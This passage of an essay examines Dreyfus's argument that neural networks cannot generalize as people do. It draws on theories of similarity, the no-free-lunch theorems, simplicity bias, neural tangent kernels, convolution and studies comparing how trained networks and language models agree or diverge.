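But Shepard worked out the positions from the learners' own responses, so the law does not determine which things are close together. Two learners could both follow the exponential curve even if one places the blue square next to the red squares and the other places it next to the blue circles.

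Amos Tversky, in a 1977 paper called "Features of Similarity", questioned whether distances can represent human judgments in the first place. A distance is the same in both directions, but his subjects judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. He proposed a formula that adds up shared features and subtracts the features that only one of the two things has:

similarity of a to b = θ × (shared features) − α × (features of a alone) − β × (features of b alone)

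Each bracket stands for the combined prominence of the features inside it, and θ, α and β are weights. If α is larger than β, the order of comparison matters. China has many prominent features that North Korea lacks, and these get more weight when China comes first.

The weights also change with the alternatives. When Tversky asked which country was most similar to Austria, people tended to choose Sweden if the other options were Poland and Hungary, but Hungary if the other options were Sweden and Norway. Blumson (2018) argues more generally that similarity as shared properties and similarity as closeness are logically independent. A distance cannot by itself reproduce a judgment that depends on the order of comparison, so researchers should be careful when they infer a network's similarities from the distances between its representations.

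Douglas Medin, Robert Goldstone and Dedre Gentner took up Goodman's challenge in "Respects for Similarity" (1993). As the encyclopedia article *Ugly duckling theorem* reports, they observed that a zebra would be more similar to a barber's pole than to a horse if stripes had enough weight. They held that the relevant respects vary with context and task, so there is no unique answer to how similar two objects are. But they thought people settle on the respects in systematic ways, partly through the act of comparing.

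There is therefore no single human standard for a network to match. People often agree once they know what the comparison is for. Thirsty people who knew what was in Goodman's three glasses would group them by their contents, and most people matching paint would group them by color. A network would have to change its standard with the situation roughly as people do, and Dreyfus thought a fixed hypothesis space prevents this. For the same reason, a measured agreement between people and a network holds only for a particular task, set of alternatives and group of people. A botanist and a gardener will disagree about which plants belong together, so a network could not match both with one answer.

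### Shadows, mirror images and Borges

Right after the tank story, Dreyfus asks why a network should have to agree with people. He grants that detecting shadows is "just as legitimate as detecting tanks", and that one might hope for exciting new generalizations from networks unlike our brains. But he thinks people would generally call such a device stupid, and he uses symmetry to show why. Our bodies lead us to see symmetrical objects as similar. He imagines a system that always classified mirror images as different, but classified objects as similar if they cast the same shadow or had any red on them, and says we would find it unteachable.

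He then quotes the Chinese encyclopedia in a story by Jorge Luis Borges, which divides animals into those belonging to the Emperor, embalmed ones, sucking pigs, stray dogs, those that look like flies from a long way off, and so on. Dreyfus calls this classification interesting but unintelligible. Each category makes sense by itself, and a palace official might well need the first, but it is hard to think of a situation where anyone would need all of them together.

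People often have to treat mirror images as different, so the examples do not quite show that the imagined system is stupid. A child learning to read must tell "b" from "d", and the two mirror-image forms of carvone smell different, one of spearmint and the other of caraway. The system's fault is that it cannot learn to group mirror images together when a teacher shows it that they belong together. The tank story gives no evidence that its network had this fault, because nobody in the story tried to retrain it.

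Whether something is teachable also depends on the teacher. A dog can distinguish scents that no person could learn to tell apart, and we do not conclude that people are unintelligent. Dreyfus partly allows for this. He calls the device stupid when it comes to joining our community or giving us new insights, and in 2002 he writes that disembodied creatures would look hopelessly stupid "to us". His claim about insights is doubtful, because chemists could test a system's predictions about which gases will react, and learn from the ones that came true, without understanding how the system classified gases. So a system we could not teach might still be intelligent by the standard of successful prediction. But an army looking for tanks would have had no use for a network that sorted forests by their shadows, even if it sorted them well.

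## Do the no-free-lunch theorems prove Dreyfus right?

The no-free-lunch theorems in machine learning, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, are a mathematical counterpart to the point that examples alone never settle how to continue. Roughly, all learning algorithms do equally well when averaged over every possible way of labelling the cases outside the training set. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, count Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem as a precursor. Some philosophers read these results as a radical form of scepticism about learning from experience. The theorems apply to people as much as to networks, so they cannot support Dreyfus by showing that people generalize better.

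### A learner without bias

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made the basic point in a 1980 technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Suppose a learner accepts every rule that fits its examples and has no reason to favour one over another. If these rules vote on a new case, they will always tie, because for every rule that gives "yes" there is another that gives "no" and agrees with it on all other cases.

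Of the four rules that fit the red squares and blue circles, two label the blue square "yes" and two label it "no". If the trainer adds a red circle labelled "no", two rules remain, and they still give the blue square different labels. A learner of this kind can only repeat the labels the trainer gave it, and it needs a bias to label new cases.

The language in which a program describes its rules can be a source of bias. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) pointed out that a fixed language may make the right concept impossible to describe, and therefore impossible to learn. They proposed a program that would extend its own language, using several sources of knowledge to recommend plausible extensions. Such a program still needs a bias to make one extension more plausible than another.

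### Wolpert's theorem

Wolpert generalized the point to all learning algorithms at once. In the version that Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, sets out, there are finitely many possible inputs and outputs. A target f assigns the correct output to every input. The learner receives m training examples and produces a hypothesis, which also assigns an output to every input. Any procedure that leads from examples to a hypothesis counts as a learning algorithm. Let C be the hypothesis's error on inputs that were not in the training set. Then, for each possible value of C,

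Σ_f P(C | f, m) is the same for every learning algorithm.

Because the sum runs over all possible targets, an algorithm that does better than another on some targets must do worse on the rest by the same total amount. A second form of the theorem applies when the training set is fixed. If all targets were equally probable beforehand, every algorithm again has the same probability of each level of error on the unseen inputs.

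The theorem covers only errors on unseen inputs, since a learner that memorized its examples would otherwise beat one that forgot them. It also requires that the training labels depend only on the target's outputs for the training inputs, so that they carry no information about its outputs for other inputs. The theorem holds when error is measured by counting mistakes, but Wolpert (1995) noted that it does not hold for squared error. Suppose the outputs are ratings of 1, 2 or 3, all equally likely. A learner that always answers 2 has an average squared error of 2/3, and one that always answers 1 has 5/3, so the first is better even without any information about the target.

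### Eight figures, five of them labelled

Suppose that figures can be red or blue, square or circular, and large or small, which makes 2³ = 8 kinds. The trainer labels the four large kinds and the small red square, giving "yes" to the squares and "no" to the circles. Three kinds remain unlabelled, and all 2³ = 8 ways of labelling them fit the training data.

One learner classifies the figures by shape. A contrary learner gives the same answers for the five training figures but the opposite answer for each of the other three.

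| Small blue square | Small red circle | Small blue circle | Errors when going by shape | Errors of the contrary learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | 0 | 3 |
| yes | no | yes | 1 | 2 |
| yes | yes | no | 1 | 2 |
| no | no | no | 1 | 2 |
| yes | yes | yes | 2 | 1 |
| no | no | yes | 2 | 1 |
| no | yes | no | 2 | 1 |
| no | yes | yes | 3 | 0 |

Each learner makes no errors on one labelling, one error on three, two errors on three, and three errors on one, for an average of 12/8 = 1.5. Any other set of answers gives the same numbers. Whatever a learner answers for the small blue square, the answer is right on four of the eight labellings and wrong on four, so the learner averages half an error on that figure. The same is true of the other two figures, so the average total is 1.5.

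This reasoning holds however the learner arrived at its answers. A person who saw the five labelled figures would almost certainly go by shape, and would also average 1.5 errors over the eight labellings. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, treats a scientist with a fixed method as a learning algorithm. If one scientist produces more accurate theories than a second in some set of universes, the second will do better in the remaining universes.

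Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that the theorems cover everyday human reasoning, since it may involve factors that no formal rule captures. Their doubt doesn't affect the example, because the count depends only on the three answers. Information beyond the five labels would make a difference. Someone who had overheard the trainer talking about squares could rule out most of the eight labellings, but so could a network that received the same information.

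### What the average assumes

Giving the eight labellings equal weight amounts to assuming that the trainer labelled each of the last three figures by tossing a coin. On that assumption, the first five labels are no guide to the sixth, however orderly they look, and even a million orderly labels would be no guide to the next. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite an early reply by Rao and colleagues, who called this a universe in which learning is impossible. All methods do equally badly there, as one would expect, but nobody has given a good reason to think that our universe is like that.

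Wolpert denies that he ever assumed the real world is uniform. He describes the uniform average as a mathematical tool for comparing algorithms. He thinks critics gain nothing by observing only that the real world is not uniform, because they would also have to say how it departs from uniformity. Some departures favour the contrary learner. He also proved a version that averages over all the ways of assigning probabilities to targets, and no algorithm comes out ahead in that version either.

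Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the same objection applies to this second average, since nothing justifies weighting all those assignments equally. They also point out that Wolpert's claims in the 1990s were stronger. He called the uniform distribution the average case and left users of an algorithm to show that their algorithm suited the world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert has to justify the average.

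The dispute matters because the theorem would otherwise undermine ordinary scientific practice. In cross-validation, researchers hold back some examples and choose the method that predicts them best. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the method that predicts them worst, beats cross-validation on as many targets as it loses. He later wrote that it is hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer anti-cross-validation, and that the general preference for cross-validation must reflect an assumption about the world, though nobody has managed to formalize it.

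Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker statement that does not depend on an average. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. In the bottom row of the table, for example, going by shape gets all three figures wrong, while the contrary learner gets them all right.

This is enough for the early steps of Dreyfus's argument, which say that something other than the examples has to settle what counts as the same type. It does not support his later claim that a network must have a human brain structure, body and needs. The fact that every learner needs some bias does not imply that they all need the same one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe a similar mistake that the philosopher Elliott Sober found in David Hume's argument about induction. Hume observed that every inference from experience requires some assumption,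 and concluded that all such inferences require the same one, the uniformity of nature.

To generalize as people do, a network needs a bias that leads it to the answers people would give, but the theorem places no condition on where that bias comes from.

### Choosing the rules first

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main reply to Wolpert is that many standard algorithms do not work from data alone. They take a second input, a model, which for present purposes is a set of rules that the user allows the algorithm to choose from. One such algorithm, empirical risk minimization, picks the rule in the set that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. If the set contains |F| rules and the n training examples come independently from the same distribution as the later cases, then on average

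error rate of the chosen rule ≤ error rate of the best rule in the set + √(ln |F| / 2n).

With two colours and two shapes, there are 16 possible rules. After 1,000 examples, the chosen rule's accuracy will on average be within about four percentage points of the best rule's. With a million possible rules, it would still be within about eight points.

One could also reverse the algorithm and pick the rule with the most training errors. By the same mathematics, this comes equally close to the worst rule in the set. A user who has reason to believe the set contains a good rule therefore has reason to prefer the original algorithm. Wolpert's theorem still holds, because if coin tosses determined all the labels, the best and worst rules in a set of moderate size would both be wrong about half the time.

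The guarantee does not establish whether the set contains a good rule. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the claim that it does needs a separate justification, which will rest on further assumptions. Dreyfus could accept their whole account and add that the person who chose the set supplied the intelligence.

That description fits modern networks less well than it fits a small set of rules chosen by hand. Sterkenburg and Grünwald single out deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, as a difficult case for their own account. A large network can represent practically any continuous function, so its set of rules excludes almost nothing and can't express anyone's bias. Billions of different settings of the connection strengths may give no training errors. The training procedure seems to favour particular ones, which tend to be simple in the sense that they have compact descriptions.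 The bias then comes from the interaction between the network and the training procedure, and no designer has written it down as a list of permitted generalizations.

### Simple rules and orderly data

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023) that networks have a general bias towards simplicity and that this bias suits the real world. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in some fixed language that produces the data. A short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs a program about as long as the record, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Of all binary strings of a given length, at most one in 512 can be produced by a program at least ten bits shorter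 than the string.

Labels assigned by tossing coins are therefore almost always incompressible. The researchers used this to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem: on a large enough set of such labels, no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing.

Real labels differ from random ones. If a trained network predicts labels better than chance, one can store the labels compactly as the network plus corrections to its predictions. Goldblum and colleagues did this with tables of data from several fields and with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs. For most of the tables and both photograph collections, the labels took up much less space than random labels would have.

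Simplicity also gives a guarantee about new cases. Suppose each rule receives a weight that halves with every extra bit in its description. If K is the length of a rule's description in bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ

error rate on new cases ≤ error rate in training + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The formula resembles the one for empirical risk minimization, with the length of the rule in place of the number of rules. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, a rule of 1,000 bits can do at most about 8 percentage points worse on new cases than in training, and a rule of 10,000 bits at most about 26 points worse. The learner may adopt any rule, but the guarantee is weak for a long rule unless there are many examples.

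In one experiment, the researchers took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and turned each row into a picture, with one point for each column. They then trained a small network of a type designed for photographs, in which neighbouring points are usually related. The neighbouring points in these pictures were unrelated, but the network still performed well, and its simplicity accounted for most of its success on new cases.

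They also tested GPT-3, a 2020 language model, on sequences of whole numbers generated by short arithmetical formulas. The formula (2 + i) × i, for instance, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The model's probability for a sequence fell exponentially as the formula grew longer, and larger versions of the model gave simple sequences higher probabilities than much smaller ones did.

This might only reflect GPT-3's enormous training data, so the researchers also generated sequences of two symbols with an untrained GPT-2, a smaller predecessor whose connection strengths were still random. It produced repetitive sequences, such as one symbol ten times in a row, far more often than coin tossing would. Training strengthened this tendency. Goldblum and colleagues note that Valle-Pérez and others had observed a similar bias in classifiers in 2018.

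These results count against two conclusions that people have drawn from the no-free-lunch theorems: that designers must put in the right bias by hand, and that every task needs its own bias. Nobody designed the image network for airline delays. GPT-2 had some bias even before training, although nobody had given it a list of acceptable sequences.

Goldblum and colleagues recommend soft inductive biases, an option missing from the designer's dilemma. A hard bias excludes some rules, while a soft bias leaves them available but favours others. In one test they combined a small image network, which did well on small collections of photographs, with a larger one that did better on a big collection. The combined system relied on the small network unless the larger one's better fit to the training data outweighed a penalty for using it. It did well on both small and large collections.

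The same mathematics partly addresses the Dreyfus brothers' suspicion of success stories that researchers had picked from many trial networks. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone picks the model that does best on 20,000 test cases from 100 million models, there is a more than 99 per cent probability that its accuracy on further cases will be less than 3.4 percentage points lower. With a thousand networks and 100 test cases, a similar calculation cannot exclude a drop of 20 points, so the suspicion was reasonable for small tests. Both calculations assume that the further cases come from the same distribution as the test cases. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish the problem they address from a trained network's failures on unusual or deliberately altered inputs.

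Wolpert had already objected to an earlier argument of this kind by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter. He wrote that they had not refuted his theorem, because they had simply assumed that the world favours hypotheses with short descriptions. Goldblum and colleagues make the same assumption, but they offer evidence for it in the compressibility of real data. That evidence comes from problems that people had already prepared for a computer, by choosing table columns that seemed relevant and sorting photographs into familiar categories. The experiments show that networks can find compact rules for such problems. This is some evidence that what is simple for a network overlaps with what people find natural, but the experiments do not measure how much.

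### Simple in which language?

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest programs for the same data differ in length by at most a constant, because one can always add a translator from one language to the other. This constant hardly matters for a large body of data, but it can determine which of two short rules is simpler when both fit the examples equally well.

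The red squares and blue circles show how. As before, call a figure "mixed" if it is exactly one of red and square, and "plain" otherwise. Suppose a language has words for red, blue, mixed and plain, but none for shapes. "Go by colour" takes one word in this language, while "go by shape" becomes "yes to whatever is red and plain, or blue and mixed". A learner that chooses the simplest rule that fits the data, judging simplicity by length, will go by colour and answer "no" for the blue square. In a second language, with words for square, circular, mixed and plain but none for colours, "go by shape" is the shorter rule, so a learner with the same preference will answer "yes".

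A network's architecture and the form of its inputs make some rules easier to express than others, even though it has no vocabulary of this sort. The tests of GPT-3 also used a language, since the researchers measured each sequence's complexity by the additions, multiplications and divisions in its formula, operations that people find simple.

A soft bias towards simplicity therefore avoids the designer's dilemma as Dreyfus stated it, but it does not guarantee human-like generalization. A network will generalize as people do only if the rules that are simple for it are also the ones that seem natural to people, and none of these theorems bears on whether they are. This match matters less when the training data are more varied. Once the trainer has labelled all four kinds of figure, a learner will give the same answers in either language. The language still matters for cases that the training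 data leave open, and Dreyfus's argument was about those cases.

A preference for simple rules is also not enough for a learner to determine when to change its standard of similarity. In both languages, the rule "go by shape for tiles and by colour for paint" is longer than either half. A learner that favours short rules will adopt the combined rule only if its training examples include both jobs and it can identify which job it is doing.

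## What decides which similarities a network picks up?

Mathematicians can write down how the architecture makes some rules simpler than others for one idealized kind of network, in which the number of units in each hidden layer tends to infinity. The network's output for a new case depends on how similar that case is to each training case, and the measure of similarity is fixed before training begins.

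### Similarity in a very wide network

Suppose a network gives 0.2 for a red square when the trainer wants 1. The training program shifts the connection strengths a little to raise that answer. The same shift also changes the network's answers to other pictures, including pictures it has never received. If correcting the red square raises the answer for the blue square almost as much, the network is treating the two figures as similar. The neural tangent kernel measures this effect:

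K(x, x′) = Σ (rate at which the output for x grows with a connection's strength) × (the same rate for x′)

The sum runs over all the connections. One small correction to the answer for x′ changes the answer for x by roughly the step size times the error at x′ times K(x, x′).

In an ordinary network, this function changes during training because the connections change. Jacot and Gabriel (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that it stays constant in the infinite-width limit. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) adds a proof that a sufficiently wide network of a common type, once fully trained, makes the same predictions as kernel regression, a standard statistical method. Its prediction is a sum over the training examples:

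output for x = Σᵢ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

The training labels determine the coefficients cᵢ but don't affect K. In its summary of the method, *Learning epidemic trajectories through Kernel Operator Learning* (2024) notes that K depends on the network's layout and on its activation function, the formula that converts a unit's input into its output.

A real network's kernel is complicated, but a simple stand-in is enough for the red squares and blue circles. Code square as +1 and circle as −1, and red as +1 and blue as −1. Then let

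K = a × (shape of one figure × shape of the other) + b × (colour of one × colour of the other)

With weights a = 4 and b = 1, the blue square has a similarity of 4 − 1 = 3 to the red square and −4 + 1 = −3 to the blue circle. Each training figure has a similarity of 5 to itself and −5 to the other. If "yes" is +1 and "no" is −1, coefficients of 0.1 for the red square and −0.1 for the blue circle reproduce both labels, because 0.1 × 5 + (−0.1) × (−5) = 1 for the red square, and the blue circle comes out at −1. The blue square then scores 0.1 × 3 + (−0.1) × (−3) = 0.6, so the network goes by shape and answers "yes". In general the blue square scores

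(a − b) / (a + b).

With the weights reversed, the score is −0.6 and the network goes by colour.

The network's score for any figure has the form p × shape + q × colour, and any p and q that add up to 1 give both training figures the right label. Of these solutions, kernel regression gives the one with the smallest norm, which here is the one that minimises p²/a + q²/b. A coefficient adds less to this sum when its feature has a larger weight, so weights of a = 4 and b = 1 give p = 0.8 and q = 0.2.

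Dreyfus was therefore quite literally right about infinitely wide networks, where the similarities come from the design and the examples supply the labels. But ordinary networks have a finite width, and their kernels change during training. If a network that starts with weights of 1 and 4 first trains on thousands of pictures in which shape matters, its weights might be closer to 4 and 1 by the time it gets to the squares and circles. Its similarities would then come partly from data, though the architecture would still affect where they start and how easily they change.

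### What convolution discounts

Image recognition shows how much a network's architecture can contribute. Rosenblatt's simple perceptrons had difficulty recognising a square in a new corner of the picture, and convolutional networks largely remove this difficulty. They apply the same small filters at every position, and each filter responds to one local pattern, such as an edge. Pooling units then pass on only the strongest response from a group of neighbouring positions.

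For example, suppose the training picture is a row of four points, 1100, and a filter adds each pair of neighbouring points.

| Picture | Active points shared with 1100 | Filter responses | Strongest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 2 |
| 0011 | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 2 |
| 1001 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |

Compared point by point, 1001 is more like the training picture than 0011 is. After pooling, 0011 is indistinguishable from the training picture, but 1001 still differs from it.

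In *Empiricism without Magic*, the philosopher of mind Buckner argues that a network's layers of filters and pooling units perform a form of abstraction. Things of the same kind often look very different because of variations such as size, position and angle, which he calls nuisance variation. A cat seen from the front may look more like a dog seen from the front than like the same cat seen from behind. Buckner borrows an image from neuroscientists, who compare the categories to sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. Each layer flattens the sheets a little, until a simple boundary can separate them. The network learns its filters from labelled pictures, so which variations it ignores is partly learned.

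The programmer still chose convolution, and Buckner accepts that this builds in a strong assumption that a feature's exact position doesn't matter to what a thing is. Dreyfus could say that the network is again relying on the designer's intelligence, but this assumption is much more general than a list of acceptable answers to one problem. It works for chairs and cats, and Buckner thinks it also helped AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, because many patterns in Go keep their significance when they are shifted or rotated on the board.

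An assumption that suits many tasks will be wrong for some. Someone laying a table needs to know whether the fork is to the left or right of the plate, and pooling seems to discard this information. But Buckner reports a surprising finding by Hong and colleagues that properties such as position were easiest to recover from the deepest layers of networks trained to recognize objects. A network could therefore ignore position when naming the fork and still keep that information for another task. This weakens the designer's dilemma, although something still has to determine when position matters.

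A large enough network without convolution could represent the same rules in principle, but Buckner argues that nobody could train one to do so in practice. Convolution therefore affects what a network is likely to learn from a realistic number of pictures more than what it can represent.

### What the trainer asks for

The training objective, meaning the outputs the trainer wants and the way the program measures error, also affects what a network treats as similar. NETtalk is a good example because its inputs contained almost no information about which letters were alike. Sejnowski and Rosenberg, in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce*, gave every letter its own input unit, so "p" was as different from "b" as from "o". But they coded the output sounds by 21 features of articulation, such as where in the mouth a speaker forms the sound and whether the vocal cords vibrate.

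The trained network's mistakes reflected the output code. It often substituted a similar sound for the right one, such as the "th" of "these" for the "th" of "thesis", and it rarely confused a vowel with a consonant. The hidden units' patterns for consonants fell into groups based largely on sound. After training on 1,000 common words, the network produced the right sound for 77 per cent of the letters in a dictionary of about 20,000 words.

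NETtalk had no mouth, but its trainers wrote the answers it learned from in a code that described what human mouths do. The network therefore picked up some similarities that depend on the body. Dreyfus would reply, correctly, that people had to supply the code. Still, NETtalk shows that a learner can acquire such similarities without having the relevant organs.

Trainers can also change the similarities by altering the training pictures. In data augmentation, they make modified copies of the training examples and keep the original labels. Suppose the trainer recolours a red square blue and adds it to the training set with the label "yes". The simple kernel now has to satisfy p + q = 1 for the red square and p − q = 1 for the blue one, so p = 1 and q = 0. The network goes entirely by shape, whatever the weights a and b were. (One blue square is enough only because this kernel has no terms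 for combinations such as "red or square".)

With augmentation, the trainer still chooses what the network should ignore. Recolouring is a good idea if the network sorts tiles by shape, but not if it matches paint. Mirror-image copies will help with photographs of tanks, but a network trained on mirrored letters with unchanged labels would have trouble telling "b" from "d".

### Easy features come first

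So far the two features have predicted the labels equally well. Even when one predicts better, a network may rely on the other because it is easier to learn.

Suppose a network is trained on 100 figures: 45 red squares, 45 blue circles, 5 blue squares and 5 red circles. The trainer labels the squares "yes" and the circles "no", so shape predicts the label every time and colour predicts it 90 times out of 100. Shape has weight a = 1 and colour has weight b = 4. At the start of training, each feature's influence grows in proportion to its weight times its correlation with the labels. For shape this is 1 × 1 = 1. For colour the correlation is (90 − 10)/100 = 0.8, which gives 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. After the first small step, colour therefore counts for about three times as much as shape, and the network wrongly labels blue squares "no".

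If training continues for long enough, the ten exceptions make the network rely on shape, and colour's influence falls to zero. If training stops early, the network gets 90 per cent of the figures right but fails on the cases that distinguish the rules. Without the ten exceptions, colour would keep its larger influence however long training continued.

"Easy" here means easy for a particular network, since a different architecture could give shape the larger weight. A rule that is easy for a network may or may not be easy for people. When it is, a person may recognize the rule and still think it a bad one. For example, a language model that learns to judge whether one sentence implies another can do well on ordinary sentence pairs by checking how many words they share, which is much simpler than working out who did what to whom.

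### Do networks trained alike generalize alike?

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) came close to testing the Dreyfus brothers' claim that networks trained alike can differ "completely" on new inputs. They took BERT, a pretrained language model that is small by current standards, and fine-tuned it 100 times on the same sentence pairs to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. All 100 runs began with the same pretrained network and differed only in the random starting strengths of a final layer and the order of the examples.

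On new pairs of the ordinary kind, the networks were almost interchangeable. Every one scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and two networks gave the same label to 93.1 per cent of the pairs on average. All 100 got the same 526 pairs wrong out of 9,815. (Some of these pairs arguably had incorrect labels, so the networks may have been right about them.)

The researchers also tested the networks on pairs for which counting shared words gives the wrong answer. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", though both contain the same words. On such swaps, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent, where guessing would have given 50. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among the 100 networks. One group made some use of syntax and did relatively well, while the other treated a sentence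 much like an unordered bag of words and failed badly. Juneja and colleagues found that the two groups' settings also lie in separate regions of low error, with higher error between them.

Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification: the training data and the ordinary test do not determine which of several rules a network will learn. This case supports the Dreyfus brothers on an important point, and the networks differed because of details that nobody would normally think worth recording. But "completely" is too strong, because the networks were reasonably consistent on five of the special test's six main categories of sentence pairs. They diverged on pairs where, as with the blue squares, two possible rules give different answers, in this case counting words and following syntax.

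How much networks diverge also depends on their architecture. In an earlier study that McCoy and colleagues describe, researchers trained 100 networks of each of six types on artificial data that fitted two different rules. Some types learned the same rule on every run. With other types, some runs strongly favoured one rule and some the other. Designers can therefore reduce the variation with a stronger inductive bias, as McCoy and colleagues suggest. They would have to choose the bias well, because networks that shared the wrong bias would all make the same mistake.

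*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports the results of fine-tuning the smaller of two versions of BERT 1,000 times to recognize paraphrases. The results bear on the brothers' suspicion of networks picked from many trials. The best 15 per cent of runs on one set of sentences were only 0.09 percentage points better than average on another set, so their apparent advantage was almost entirely luck. The true error rate over all sentences of this kind varied more between runs of the larger version, with an estimated standard deviation of 2.08 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller one. Choosing the best run of the larger version would therefore have helped somewhat with ordinary sentences, but a run that does better on those may not do better on unusual ones.

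Dreyfus's evidence that networks differ came from NETtalk, and it is weaker than he made it sound. Sejnowski and Rosenberg compared three networks that started from different random connection strengths. The final strengths were completely different, and the researchers generally could not match a hidden unit in one network with a unit that did the same job in another. But they also averaged the pattern of hidden activity for each of the 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as in "cat". When they grouped these averages by distance, all three networks produced the same hierarchy apart from some details, with vowels and consonants completely separate.

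In a note, Dreyfus concedes that the relations among the activity patterns were consistent whatever the starting strengths, but he sets the result aside because the structure depended on the correct pronunciation as well as on the letter. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that NETtalk extracted a theory of spelling from the text alone. For his objection about similarity, though, the consistent relations matter more than the inconsistent units, because they show that the three networks learned to treat largely the same things as alike. The networks are therefore unlikely to disagree completely about new words, though they may still give different answers.

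### Do different networks converge?

The networks in these experiments shared an architecture and a training set. But Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even if one network trains on pictures and another on text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, and suggested that the representations are converging on a statistical model of reality. If they are right, Dreyfus's worry about arbitrary similarities should fade as networks improve.

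Researchers can compare a picture network with a text network by using captioned pictures. For each picture, they find, say, the ten other pictures whose representations are closest to it in the picture network, then do the same for its caption in the text network. If three of the ten captions belong to any of the ten pictures, the overlap for that item is 0.3. With 1,000 items, two unrelated networks would have an average overlap of 10/999, or about 1 per cent.

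Other measures compare all the distances or correlations at once and can mislead. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that wider networks score higher on such measures even if their representations are unrelated. Greater depth also raises scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 24-layer networks give 576 chances to find a high score.

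Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, then repeating the whole search for the best match. They counted a score as agreement only to the extent that it exceeded the typical score for shuffled data. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared from the measures that compare whole representations. The overlap between nearest neighbours remained, but the distances to those neighbours did not show the same agreement. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are near each other.

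*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The researchers connected all the items in each representation with the shortest possible set of links (a minimum spanning tree) and counted how many links two representations shared. After the correction, this overlap also rose with the networks' capability. Agreement fell when the researchers also required linked items to be a similar distance apart in both representations, and the trend weakened as this requirement became stricter.

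By Shepard's law, the chance of extending a response to a new case falls with distance. The red square could therefore be the blue square's nearest neighbour in two networks but near enough to share its label in only one. So convergence on neighbours would make networks' answers more alike, but the answers could still differ, especially for cases far from all the training examples.

It is also unclear what the networks are converging on. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), which rejects the Platonic version, Huh and colleagues have in mind a representation in which the similarity of two events reflects how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

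log (P(a, b) / [P(a) P(b)])

If forks and plates each appear in 10 per cent of scenes and together in 5 per cent, they occur together five times as often as they would by chance. The critics object that the probabilities of events in the world are not a representation, so representations cannot converge to them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus about what representations converge to, and that performance and similarity are linked only when similarity is measured by neighbour overlap.

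If the agreement comes from co-occurrence, networks could be converging because their training data all record the same human habits, such as eating from plates with forks. This would count against the Platonic hypothesis as a claim about reality, but also against Dreyfus, who did not consider that networks could learn human similarities indirectly in this way.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers of mind call the disjunction problem, which resembles the tank story. If an internal state occurs when either tanks or sunlit forests are present, correlations alone cannot determine whether it represents tanks, sunlight, or "tanks or sunlight". Two networks trained on the same misleading photographs would have well-aligned representations, and both would fail on a cloudy day. Measured agreement between networks therefore does not prove that they have picked up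 the intended similarity.

Researchers have compared language models' answers as well as their representations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten possible answers, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers and similar characteristics.

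These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that no two networks generalize similarly, but they have other possible explanations. A question with a wrong official answer would make two correct models look as if they shared an error, and people who write multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong answers tempting. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same text. Exam questions are also ordinary input for a language model, and the BERT networks agreed on ordinary sentence pairs too, including many they got wrong. Their differences became clear only on sentences with swapped subjects and objects.

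The brothers reasoned that if networks disagree, there is little reason to trust any particular one. Agreement may not be much reason to trust them either. Kim and colleagues had some language models grade others' answers and found that a grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

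## Do trained networks rely on cues that people would ignore?

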